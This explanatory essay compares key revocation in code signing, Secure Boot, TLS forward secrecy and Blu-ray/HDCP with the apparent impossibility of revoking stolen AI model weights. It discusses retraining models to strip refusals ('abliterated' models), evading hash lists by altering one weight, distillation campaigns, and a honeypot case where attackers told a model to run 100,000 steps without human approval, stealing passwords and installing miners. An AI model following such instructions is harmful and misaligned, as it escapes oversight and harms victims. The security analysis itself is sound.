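Finally, a device that checks signatures needs room to store a list of what to refuse. Computers typically have 32 kB for Secure Boot's forbidden list. In 2020, the response to a set of flaws called BootHole added 150 program hashes and three certificates to that list. These took up 10 kB, according to a calculation by Red Hat's developers quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*. With earlier entries, the list came to almost 15 kB, which left room for only one more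 addition of that size.

Forbidding a certificate takes much less space than forbidding every program signed under it, but it also blocks the safe programs. Version numbers avoid this problem. Microsoft's newer boot managers compare their own number with a minimum stored in the firmware and don't run if their number is lower, so Microsoft can revoke earlier releases by raising the minimum. Only the forbidden list can stop releases that predate this check. Linux developers use a similar scheme for shims. Burmashev (2024) notes in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions* that some updates in 2024 caused failures on computers set up to start more than one operating system.

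Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger than current ones, so Microsoft's guidance for computers that will use them requires at least 256 kB of firmware storage for all Windows and Secure Boot settings. Manufacturers can include this much memory in new models but can't add it to computers they have already sold.

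## What revocation leaves undone: old signatures, recorded messages and released content

Once a computer has the update that forbids the old Windows boot managers, it refuses them the next time it starts, but the update does nothing about passwords that BlackLotus has already stolen from it. Similarly, all the remedies described so far change what verifiers will accept in future, but don't undo anything that happened while verifiers still accepted the key.

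How much revocation leaves undone depends on whether the thief still needs a verifier. Someone who signs malware with a stolen key needs a verifier to accept the signature on each new computer the malware reaches. But someone who recorded encrypted messages and later stole the key can read them without a verifier. Films sold on disc are the case most like model weights, because the owner is protecting a file that is useful in itself.

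### How computers check old software

A software company signs its programs so that computers can tell who made them and whether anyone has altered them. Its build system computes a hash of the program, signs the hash with the company's private key, and attaches the signature and certificate to the file. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), a study of Windows, explains that the customer's computer checks both when it first sees the program and again from time to time.

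These certificates typically last one to three years, but people use programs for longer. To avoid re-signing and redistributing every old program, the company can get a timestamp from a time-stamping authority, an outside organisation that certifies when the company signed the file. If that date is within the certificate's life, Windows accepts the program even after the certificate expires.

Expiry therefore protects much less than it does on the web. A thief can get timestamps too, so the signature on malware he signs before the certificate expires stays valid indefinitely unless the authority revokes the certificate.

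The signing date has to come from someone the thief doesn't control. Windows made an exception for certain drivers, which are programs that run with very high privileges, and still loaded them if their signatures dated from before 29 July 2015. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found attackers exploiting this exception by using free tools to backdate signatures made with expired certificates, whose private keys anyone could download from GitHub.

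### Choosing the date of a revocation

An authority that revokes a certificate also has to choose the date from which the revocation applies, because old signatures can remain valid after the certificate stops being valid. Windows rejects signatures timestamped after that date and still accepts earlier ones.

Suppose a company gets a certificate on 1 January and signs honest programs in February, May and September. A thief copies the key in June and uses it to sign malware on 10 July and 3 October. In December an antivirus company finds the October malware, but nobody knows about the July malware yet.

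| Revocation applies from | July malware | October malware | February and May programs | September program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 3 October | Accepted | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| 10 July | Refused | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| 1 January | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The authority would probably choose 3 October, the earliest abuse it knows of, and miss the July malware. Choosing 1 January would block all the malware without anyone having to find it first, but Windows would also treat every legitimate program the company signed with that key as unsigned and warn users that the publisher is unknown. No date separates the legitimate programs from the malware, because the company kept using the key after the theft.

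This overlap is common. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, found that owners kept signing honest software with 78 percent of stolen certificates after the theft, which suggests that they had not noticed it. Malware signed with a stolen key was first detected on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, an average of 66 days after it was signed. Authorities then needed more time to publish the revocation. Kim and colleagues had earlier measured this delay at an average of 171 days, and a median of 38, from the first detection of the signed malware.

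Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) noticed that timestamped malware could still pass Windows' checks after its certificate was revoked, and proposed "hard" revocation, which applies from the certificate's issue date. Certificate authorities were slow to adopt it. Of the 5,410 revoked certificates that Kim and colleagues examined, 83 percent had a revocation date later than the issue date. Zhao and colleagues found hard revocation in 70 percent of 1,354 cases, but they counted only certificates used to sign malicious or unwanted programs, where there is more reason to use it. In 24 percent of their cases, the authority had set the revocation date too late, which left 2,792 of these programs with valid signatures.

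Even a backdated revocation works only forwards, because it changes only how computers will treat an old signature from now on. It cannot recover whatever the July malware stole from a customer who ran it in August.

Some certificates can no longer be revoked. Windows expects a certificate authority to sign its revocation list with the same intermediate key that signed the certificate. When the intermediate's own certificate expires, a European standard may require the authority to destroy that key, and the authority then cannot sign a new list. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates". They counted 3,789 of them among 9,725 unrevoked certificates that attackers had abused. Most had an expired intermediate, but 411 came from authorities that had closed. One large authority confirmed that it could not revoke a certificate the researchers had reported, because the intermediate had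 expired.

Destroying an old key is normally good practice, since nobody can steal it afterwards, but in this case it also removes the only means of revoking what the key signed. Even a published revocation may have no effect if the computer cannot retrieve it, because Windows, like many browsers, usually soft-fails, meaning it accepts a certificate whose revocation status it cannot check. Kim and colleagues found 13 revocation lists that they could never reach in about five months.

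### OpenAI's signing certificates in 2026

On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a free library that programs use to send requests over the web. CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI* (2026) reports that the affected packages had nearly 100 million weekly downloads and that Microsoft attributed the attack to North Korean hackers. An automated task that OpenAI used to sign its Mac programs downloaded the malware.

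The task had access to the signing certificate and related credentials for ChatGPT's desktop program, the Atlas browser and two versions of the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. The task had requested software by a label that could be moved to a different version, as many victims of the Trivy attack had.

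OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the signing material, partly because of when the malware ran and when the task received the certificate. It also found no sign of misuse. But a thief with the key could have signed a fake ChatGPT that Macs would accept as OpenAI's, so OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen. On 10 April it announced that it would revoke the certificate on 8 May.

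Waiting four weeks would normally give a thief four more weeks to use the key. OpenAI could wait because Macs also check for notarization, Apple's approval of a program after an automatic scan. OpenAI stopped new approvals under the old certificate, so a new fake would have had a valid signature but no approval, and macOS would have blocked it unless the user overrode the block. Existing programs already had their approvals, and OpenAI reviewed them and found none that were unexpected. Much like the log timestamps that Chrome checks, these approvals separated old signatures from new ones using records the thief didn't control.

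OpenAI's post is inconsistent about what would stop working. The main text says that after 8 May macOS would block new downloads and launches of programs signed with the old certificate. The Q&A below it says that macOS might block new downloads and *first-time* launches, which would spare programs already in use. OpenAI also warned that older versions would get no more updates or support and "may not be functional". A customer with an old copy could not tell whether it would still open, so the safe course was to update it.

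Some companies had extra work because they allow only approved programs on their Macs. OpenAI told them that a rule based on its developer account number might not need to change, but that any rule based on the certificate's fingerprint had to change.

On 13 May, five days after the first revocation date, OpenAI announced a second. Malware that spread through TanStack, a collection of free JavaScript libraries, had reached two employees' computers and taken a limited number of credentials from OpenAI's internal code repositories. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), these repositories contained signing certificates for its Mac, Windows and iOS programs, and the keys for its Android programs were also affected. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that would have blocked the malicious package, but the two computers didn't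 have them yet.

OpenAI again found no misuse, stopped new approvals and gave Mac users time to update, this time until 12 June. It told Windows and iOS users they didn't need to do anything. The version numbers in the two posts show that the outdated Mac programs now included those signed with the replacement certificate from April. Mac users who had updated ChatGPT because of the Axios attack had to update it again within about two months.

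These revocations caused OpenAI's customers little trouble, since the programs could update themselves and nobody had found a fake. If a thief had distributed a fake before OpenAI stopped the approvals, an early revocation could have kept it off more computers, but it could not have recovered passwords stolen from people who had already run it.

### How a stolen key opens old messages

Suppose an eavesdropper records a customer's encrypted visit to her bank. He can't read it, but he keeps it. A year later he copies the private key from the bank's server. If the server used an older method of agreeing on a key, the visit went like this:

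1. The server sent its certificate, which contains its public key.
2. The browser chose a random session key, encrypted it with the public key and sent it to the server.
3. The server decrypted the session key with its private key, and both sides used it to encrypt the rest of the visit.

A small version of the RSA cipher shows what the recording contains. The public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To send the session key 5, the browser raises it to the power of 3, which gives 125, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 26. The eavesdropper records the 26. Once he has the private key, he raises 26 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, the session key, which lets him decrypt the whole visit, including the customer's password.

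He can do this for every visit he recorded while the server used that key. The bank may have revoked the certificate long ago, but he can work on his own computer without checking a revocation list. A site that lost its key to Heartbleed could therefore have exposed messages from before the bug became public, even if its owner replaced and revoked the certificate the same day.

### Forward secrecy

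A protocol has forward secrecy if a later theft of the long-term key does not expose past messages. To achieve this, the browser and server usually make a temporary secret for each visit and erase it afterwards, and the server uses its long-term key only for signing.

In a small example of this method, called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, both sides use the public numbers 5 and 23. The browser picks a secret number, 3, raises 5 to that power and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 10. The server picks 9 and sends 11, the remainder of 5⁹. It signs the exchange with its long-term key so that the browser knows the 11 came from the bank. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

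browser: 11³ = 1,331, which leaves 20

server: 10⁹ = 1,000,000,000, which leaves 20

Both now have 20 as the session key, although neither sent it. At the end of the visit they erase 3, 9 and 20.

The eavesdropper's recording contains 10, 11, the signature and the encrypted visit. If he steals the server's long-term key a year later, he can forge the server's signatures, but that key never encrypted anything in the recording. To read the visit, he would have to work out 3 from 10 or 9 from 11. He could try every possibility with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with numbers as large as those in real systems. A large quantum computer might be able to do it, so forward secrecy does not protect recordings if someone later breaks the mathematics.

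Revocation and forward secrecy protect different periods. The table assumes that the thief has copied only the server's long-term key.

| When the visit took place | Without forward secrecy | With forward secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | Thief can decrypt any recording | Safe |
| After the theft, while the server still uses the key | Thief can decrypt any recording, or imitate the site | Thief can only imitate the site |
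| After the server changes its key, while browsers accept the old one | Thief can only imitate the site | Thief can only imitate the site |
| After browsers refuse the old key | Safe | Safe |

Forward secrecy works by destroying a key before a thief can copy it, since destroying it afterwards would leave the thief's copy intact. The owner must therefore have forward secrecy in place before anyone records the messages. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the web's encryption protocol, no longer lets browsers send a session key encrypted with the server's long-term key.

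The server also has to erase everything that could recreate the session key. To speed up repeat visits, some older servers give the browser an encrypted copy of the session key, called a session ticket. If the server encrypts all its tickets with one key and keeps that key for months, anyone who steals it can decrypt recorded tickets and use the session keys inside to decrypt the recorded visits. Forward secrecy protects messages only while they cross the network. Storm-0558 took its 60,000 State Department emails from mailboxes, where Microsoft's servers had to be able to read them.

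### Excluding a player from new discs

The film industry had to plan for customers taking apart their Blu-ray players and stealing the decryption keys inside. A player may never connect to the internet, and its maker can't assume that it will store anything from one disc to the next, so any information about stolen keys has to come on the disc that the customer is trying to play.

Blu-ray discs use the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) to encrypt films. Each player has a set of device keys, and each disc has the encrypted film and a file called the Media Key Block. The player uses its device keys to compute a media key from the Media Key Block, and it needs that media key to decrypt the film.

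If the block contained the media key encrypted separately for each of two billion players, at 16 bytes each, it would take up more than 30 GB, and a basic Blu-ray disc holds 25 GB. The designers therefore needed to encrypt the media key for large groups of players at once while still excluding any player with stolen keys. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012) uses a method called subset difference, which Naor, Naor and Lotspiech first presented at a conference in 2001 and describe in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2002).

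Suppose there are only eight players. The method divides them into two branches of four, each branch into two pairs, and each pair into two single players. A group consists of everyone in one branch except those in a smaller branch inside it, and every group has its own key. To revoke some players, AACS LA picks groups that together contain every player except the revoked ones.

| Revoked players | Groups that receive the media key | Encrypted copies |
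|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–8 without 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 1–4 without 3; 5–8 without 6 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1–8 without 1–4; 1–2 without 1; 3–4 without 3 | 3 |

For *r* revoked players, the disc needs at most 2*r* − 1 encrypted copies, however many players exist. The proof starts with two revoked players whose smallest shared branch contains no other revoked player. At most two groups cover everyone else in that branch, one for each half. The whole branch then counts as a single revoked player, and the process repeats. After *r* − 1 steps, only one revoked player is left, and the steps have added at most 2(*r* − 1) groups. One more group may be needed for the players outside the last branch.

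Revoking 1,000 players therefore takes at most 1,999 copies, or about 32 kB. In simulations, Naor and colleagues found a lower average of about 1.25 copies per revoked player when those players were chosen at random. Revoking a whole branch takes no more copies than revoking one player, so a licensing body that puts all of one manufacturer's players in the same branch can exclude them together with few copies.

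### What each player stores

A player belongs to so many groups that storing a key for each would take far too much memory. The method instead has the player compute most of the keys from a few starting values called labels.

Some groups consist of all eight players except those in one smaller branch. To make keys for these groups, the licensing body gives the top branch a random label. A one-way calculation, which is easy to do but impractical to reverse, turns any branch's label into the labels of its two halves and the key for the group that leaves that branch out. Anyone with a branch's label can therefore compute the labels and keys of every branch inside it, but not those of the larger branches that contain it.

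Player 3 receives the labels of the branches beside its own path through the tree, which are 5–8, 1–2 and 4. From these it can compute the key for any group of players that includes it. It cannot compute the key for "everyone without 3", because that key comes from the label of 3, which is derived from the labels of 1–8, 1–4 and 3–4, and player 3 has none of these labels. Player 5 has the label of 1–4, so it can compute the labels of 3–4 and 3, and then the key. When AACS LA revokes player 3, every other player can still compute this key.

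The licensing body repeats this with a new random label for each smaller branch. Player 3 gets three labels for the tree of eight, two for its branch of four and one for its pair, plus a key for discs made when nobody has been revoked. That makes seven. For *N* players, the number is

½(log₂ *N*)² + ½ log₂ *N* + 1.

With 2³¹ (about two billion) players, each would store 497 values. According to a reader's comment on *AACS* (2007), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, AACS roughly halves this to 253 by using 512 separate trees instead of one. If the comment is right, the disc may need up to 512 extra copies of the media key, which take up only 8 kB.

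### Why old discs stay readable

AACS revocation applies only to new discs, because the factory presses the Media Key Block into each disc and nobody can change it afterwards. If AACS LA revokes a player in June, a film pressed in July will exclude it, but the player and any program that uses its stolen keys will still open a film pressed in May. Honest customers can therefore keep using the discs they paid for, but a thief also keeps access to the whole existing catalogue. Naor and colleagues promised only that leaked keys would be useless for future transmissions.

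To revoke a player, the licensing body first has to find out whose keys the thief is using. The 2002 paper gives a method for doing this when nobody can take the pirate program apart. The investigator sends the program specially encrypted messages and sees which ones it can decrypt. The results don't always identify every stolen key, but they are enough to encrypt future films so that the program can't open them.

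The process has to be repeated whenever another key leaks. In April 2007 the AACS consortium announced that it had revoked the keys of two software players, PowerDVD and WinDVD, and their users had to install new versions to play new films. On 23 May, 37 days later, someone published a key that worked with the next version of the Media Key Block. Software players were an easy target because the keys have to be in the computer's memory while a film plays, and the computer's owner can search for them there.

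Recordings cause another problem for broadcasters that use the same method. Suppose a television company revokes a subscriber's keys, and he goes on recording its encrypted films. If he subscribes again next year, his new keys could open everything he recorded in the meantime. Naor and colleagues suggest treating every key that the company has not yet issued as revoked. Keys issued next year then can't open films broadcast this year, and because unissued keys sit side by side in the tree, excluding them takes little space.

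### The HDCP master key

AACS can exclude one player because that player's keys are not enough to work out anyone else's. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed to encrypt video between a player and a television, lost this protection in September 2010, when someone published its master key online. Intel confirmed that the key was genuine.

The master key is a table of secret numbers from which the licensing body computes every device's private keys. In a small example, the table has two rows, 3 5 and 5 2, and each device has a public identity made of two numbers. For each row, the licensing body multiplies the identity's two numbers by the matching numbers in the row and adds the products to get one of the device's private keys.

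| Device | Public identity | Private keys |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 1, 2 | 13, 9 |
| Television | 2, 1 | 11, 12 |

When the customer connects them, the devices exchange identities. Each multiplies its private keys by the matching numbers in the other's identity and adds the results. The player gets 13 × 2 + 9 × 1 = 35, and the television gets 11 × 1 + 12 × 2 = 35. They use this shared number to set up the encryption.

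If a thief has only the television's private keys, the licensing body can add its identity to a list on new discs, and players that read the list will refuse it. But a thief with the master table can invent a new identity, such as 3, 1, and compute its private keys, 14 and 17. The player will accept it because both sides compute 48. If the licensing body blocks that identity, the thief can immediately make another. The real system's table has 40 rows and 40 columns and allows about 138 billion identities. Blocking every identity the thief could use would also block every television customers had bought.

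The leak therefore exposed the keys of every device built for that version of HDCP, including those not yet sold. Intel could design later versions with different keys, but it couldn't put them into existing equipment. AACS could fail in the same way if someone stole the secrets behind its labels. Naor and colleagues note that the licensing body can generate all the labels from one key to save storage, and suggest splitting its work among several servers so that a thief can't get everything from one server.

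### The key and the film

Even if AACS LA revokes a pirate's player immediately, it can't affect a film he has already decrypted and saved. The saved copy plays on any computer, without device keys or a Media Key Block, and so do the copies he gives to other people. Naor and colleagues did not aim to prevent this copying. They wanted to stop pirates from using the legal distribution system, so that pirates would have to build their own, and left those pirate systems to other measures.

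A film studio can hide a different mark in each customer's copy. If a copy leaks, the studio can use the mark to identify the customer and revoke their keys. This may stop the customer from leaking the next film, but people who have the leaked one can keep watching and copying it.

The player's keys are a credential, which the owner can arrange for others to refuse. A thief who already has the film those keys protected doesn't need anyone to accept it, so revoking the keys is too late to protect that film.

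The same key can be on either side of this distinction. For next year's discs, a player's device keys are a credential that AACS LA can still make useless. For a disc the thief already has, the keys give him the film, because he has everything he needs to decrypt it. Likewise, an eavesdropper who had recorded the customer's visit could use the bank's private key to recover her password. To assess the damage from a theft, the owner therefore has to ask what encrypted data the thief already holds, as well as which keys he took.

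## The argument that stolen weights cannot be revoked

A decrypted film plays on any computer, and the studio can do nothing about the copies people have already saved. Many specialists in AI security think a stolen model is in the same position. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. An owner can revoke a stolen secret only if the thief needs someone else to accept it, and that party can refuse.
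2. Running a model takes weights, inference code and hardware, and nobody has to accept the weights.
3. The owner cannot reach every copy.
4. Changing or retiring the original leaves the stolen copy as it was.

If all four are true, the owner cannot make the stolen copy useless.

The first premise is close to a definition, since revocation means telling verifiers to refuse something. Together with the second, it excludes revocation in that narrow sense. A developer whose model was stolen would be just as happy with another remedy that worked, so the third premise excludes destroying the thief's copies, and the fourth excludes rotation.

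Suppose a thief copies a bank's private key and an AI developer's model weights. The bank can recover by changing its key and having the old certificate revoked. The developer can change every password, switch off its own copy of the model and train a better one, but the thief can still run the stolen copy on his own machines, and it will work exactly as it did before.

### Who makes the claim

In its 2024 report on securing weights, RAND counted at least one known case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It also warned that a thief with the weights could abuse the model almost without restraint. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) list as a separate risk that a developer cannot decommission a model after a release or leak, because it no longer controls the model or its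 use. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) extends this to the systems that other people build with leaked weights.

Developers' policies focus on preventing theft. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that every policy it reviewed included a commitment to secure the weights of more dangerous models.

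Most of the evidence comes from models that developers published deliberately. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

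The comparison supports the second and fourth premises better than the third, because a published model may have millions of copies, while there may be only one copy of a stolen model.

### People who could refuse the thief

One objection to the second premise is that a thief depends on many other people. Unless he owns enough suitable computers, he has to rent them from a cloud company, which can close his account. If he sells access to the model, he needs customers, and a court may order him to stop.

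These people can refuse the thief, but he can take the stolen weights to someone else. The thief who stole the bank's key can't choose a different browser, because the browser belongs to the customer he wants to deceive. Revocation depends on whether the thief needs acceptance from a particular party he can't replace.

If cloud companies shared a list of hashes of stolen model files, similar to Secure Boot's forbidden list, a thief could evade it by changing a single weight from 0.7312 to 0.7313. The file would then have a completely different hash, but the model's answers would be practically the same, and the thief could make another variant if that one were listed too. A list works against stolen keys because a private key with one wrong digit no longer matches the public key in the certificate. A cloud company could instead search for files that resemble the stolen one, but it would have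 to inspect its customers' data, and the thief could avoid any company that did.

The model itself could also be the party that refuses, since developers train models to turn down dangerous requests. A thief can leave out the separate programs that developers run to check questions and answers, but the trained refusals are part of the weights, so he has to change the weights to remove them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the risk that safeguards will be removed as a reason for protecting weights. Casper and colleagues report that users have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Models altered to stop refusing are called "abliterated". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 search results for them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

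Trained refusals depend on the request, not on who makes it, so the thief can use the model for ordinary work without removing them. To prevent this, the developer would have to build in a check on the user before the theft, for example with weights that run only with permission.

### An encrypted copy without its key

Suppose a thief breaks into a storage system on Monday and copies a file of encrypted weights, but can't find the key. On Tuesday the developer notices the theft, re-encrypts its own copy with a new key and destroys the old key, including any backups. On Wednesday the thief breaks into the system that holds the keys and steals the new one. The new key can't decrypt the file he copied on Monday, and no copy of the old key remains.

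The developer has made the stolen file useless without access to the thief's copy, as long as nobody breaks the encryption. If Monday's file included a wrapped data key, the developer must also destroy the wrapping key. Like forward secrecy, this remedy depends on destroying a key before the thief can copy it.

Encryption protects weights only against theft from storage. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that anyone who wants to use the weights has to decrypt them first. Servers that answer customers' questions therefore need the decrypted weights or the means to decrypt them, and a thief who controls such a server may be able to take both. So the second premise applies only to a thief who can read the weights he has copied.

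### Half the weights

Weight files are so large that a developer may have time to interrupt a theft. Gipiškis and colleagues describe hardware that limits how fast data can leave a data centre, so that copying the weights takes long enough for someone to notice. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes 11.6 days. If the developer cuts the connection after six days, the thief has about half the file.

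A model with only two weights shows how a thief who has some of the weights could recover the rest. The model multiplies its input by the first weight, 3, and the result by the second, 4, so an input of 2 gives 24. A thief who has only the first weight can calculate the intermediate result, 6. If he can also use the developer's public service, he can send it a 2, receive 24 and work out that the missing weight is 24 ÷ 6 = 4.

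With a real model, the thief would be missing billions of weights, and the model includes steps other than multiplication, so he couldn't find them by division. He would have to train replacements, which requires data and computing power. Half a model probably gives him a head start, but it is hard to say how large. In the secret-sharing scheme described earlier, by contrast, a single share reveals nothing.

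The developer can also make the rest of the file harder for a thief to use. In the small model, it could double the first weight to 6 and halve the second to 2. Customers would still get 24, but a thief who combined the old 3 with the new 2 would get 12. Real models allow similar changes, such as reordering the numbers that one round of the calculation passes to the next and reordering the weights on both sides to match. A thief with enough of both versions might be able to undo this. In the small model, he could do so easily by comparing his 12 with one correct answer.

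So the fourth premise is true only once the thief has all he needs of the file. Until then, changing the original can affect what he ends up with.

### One thief and one disk

Suppose an employee copies a complete, readable set of weights to a single disk and tells nobody. The police seize the disk the next morning, before he has run the model or made another copy. The developer has recovered completely, and the third premise is false in this case.

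It is hard to confirm that the seized disk held the only copy. The employee may have put a second copy in a drawer or on a rented server, and the disk might show no trace of it. If the thief works for a foreign intelligence service, the police will probably never see the disk.

A bank whose key is stolen doesn't need to know how many copies exist or who has them, because one revocation disables them all. Stolen weights have to be searched for, which gets harder with every copy, and a single missed copy is enough to replace all the others. The third premise is therefore a good working assumption, though it may not hold in every case. A developer should still try to recover the disk, but it shouldn't assume afterwards that the weights are secret again.

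### Public leaks and takedowns

When someone posts stolen weights in public, the developer can at least see where they are, and websites will often remove the files on request. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model from distribution can make it much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. If 500 people download a model before the website removes it, the removal may keep others from downloading it, but any of the 500 can upload it again.

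RAND's count of one or two irreversible leaks refers to models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so taking down any one website could not stop the sharing. Meta sent copyright notices to websites, including one to GitHub about a program that downloaded the weights. The notices made LLaMA a little harder to find, but by then hobbyists were running it on their own laptops.

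People also built new models from LLaMA. Researchers from Berkeley and other universities published the chatbot Vicuna as a set of differences to add to LLaMA's weights, to avoid distributing Meta's file. Anyone with LLaMA's weights could then reconstruct Vicuna, whether they had Meta's permission or had the leaked copy. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download.

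In January 2024, an anonymous user put a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. The watermark could help Mistral identify the customer, but it didn't stop the model from running. Mensch suggested giving Mistral credit and did not demand that the uploader remove the file. Users converted the compressed weights into a form they could train further and blended them with other models to make descendants such as Midnight Miqu.

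LLaMA and Miqu reached the public through people who had been allowed to use them, or through those people's employees. In October 2022, by contrast, attackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, an American company that offers AI writing and drawing tools. They took the software and weights of its image generator, which then spread by BitTorrent. Hobbyists blended the weights into other image models. Many users believe that Anything V3, a popular model for anime-style pictures, came partly from the leak. Blending changes the values of the weights, so NovelAI could not find the blended models by searching for its own file, and deleting the original would not have affected them.

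### No confirmed theft of a leading closed model

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a leading AI developer and stealing a private model's weights. The closest recent case is another incident at Mistral. In May 2026, criminals calling themselves TeamPCP spread malware through TanStack, in the same attack that reached two OpenAI employees' computers. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group then offered to sell 450 of Mistral's code repositories for no more than $25,000.

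Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a system for managing code, but said they had not reached its core repositories, hosted services or research environments. The group advertised about five gigabytes of source code for training and running models. At two bytes per weight, five gigabytes could hold at most 2.5 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model has. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that similar code was on sale again in September and Mistral denied a second break-in.

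The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that thefts haven't happened, because a developer may not notice a theft or may not announce it. Without a confirmed case, there has also been no public test of a developer's recovery plan against a real theft of this kind.

### Whether the thief's advantage is permanent

If stolen weights cannot be revoked, the thief can keep running the model, but whether he keeps an advantage depends on what the model is still worth to him. Meta's original LLaMA runs as well today as it did in 2023, but few people would bother to steal it now that much better models are free to download. The advantage is permanent only if the model stays better than anything the thief could get legally and the people it is used against never learn to defend themselves.

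The strongest disagreement is about this premise. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, based on RAND's scale from 1 to 5, and considers what would happen after a theft.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning about a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Greatly assist cyberattacks | 2+ | Automated defences and changes in society could reduce the harm |
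| Help people with modest resources make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some defences are hard to build, but the people it would help most are unlikely to manage the theft |
| Substantially speed up AI research | 3 | The effects could be long-lasting, though whole systems matter more than the weights alone |
| Fully automate AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing could soon build far more capable models |

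Google argues that the innovation lost to stricter security against cyberattack misuse would probably outweigh the benefits. If defenders use AI to find and repair the flaws that a stolen model could exploit, the model becomes less dangerous even though the copy is unchanged. This is a serious argument against treating every theft as a permanent loss. But the developer still can't disable the copy, and the repairs may take months.

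The last two rows of the table show how a thief's advantage could outlast the usefulness of the stolen model. Suppose he uses the model for a year to develop his own. By then the stolen model may be out of date, but he still has the new one and whatever he learned by building it.

Nobody seems to have argued publicly that a developer can revoke a complete, readable copy that has no lock built into it. The four premises are convincing support for the narrower claim that such a copy cannot be revoked. People who worry about theft and people who think society could adapt to it can both accept these premises.

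### Stolen access to a model

A thief can also use a model without taking its weights. Someone who steals a customer's access token, often called an API key, can ask the model questions at the customer's expense. Another thief might look for companies that run models on their own servers and have forgotten to protect those servers.

The security company Symantec studied this in the summer of 2026 with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people looking for usable models, trying stolen API keys or searching for exposed settings files. One group sent the decoy its full instructions for an automated attack. The group told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps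 without asking a person for approval, finding vulnerable computers, stealing passwords and data, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency for the attackers.

Attackers who reach a model through a stolen API key or an open server save money and hide behind the victim's account, but they need the server to answer every request. The developer checks the API key, so it can stop the attack at the next request by refusing the stolen one. An owner who has left a server open can disconnect it just as quickly. Neither the developer nor the owner can undo the break-ins that the model has already helped with or recover the answers it has given.

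Attackers can also come back with another account. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, said the leading American companies have had "mixed success" against misuse, partly because stricter checks make their products less convenient for everyone else. A ban at least ends the use of that account, but a developer whose weights were stolen would have no account to ban.

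### Distillation

Distillation falls between stolen access and stolen weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defines it as training a second model on a first model's outputs so that it learns to reproduce the first model's knowledge and abilities. The first model is usually called the teacher and the second the student. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until its answers are similar. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a competitor does it without permission.

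In a simple case, the teacher squares any number it receives, and the student can only multiply its input by one weight and add another. The student's developer sends the teacher a 1 and a 2, gets back 1 and 4, and finds that the weights 3 and −2 reproduce both answers. The teacher's owner then closes the developer's account. The student still returns 1 and 4 for those inputs, because its weights are on the developer's computer. But for an input of 3 it returns 7 instead of 9, because it only approximates the teacher.

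The owner can cut off access, but the competitor keeps any copy it has already trained. Cutting off access helps most before the competitor has collected enough answers to train a copy. It also stops the competitor from asking about whatever the first attempt missed.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running three large campaigns that sent Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 of the requests to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic identified the companies from technical data about the requests, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and Anthropic supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to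 China.

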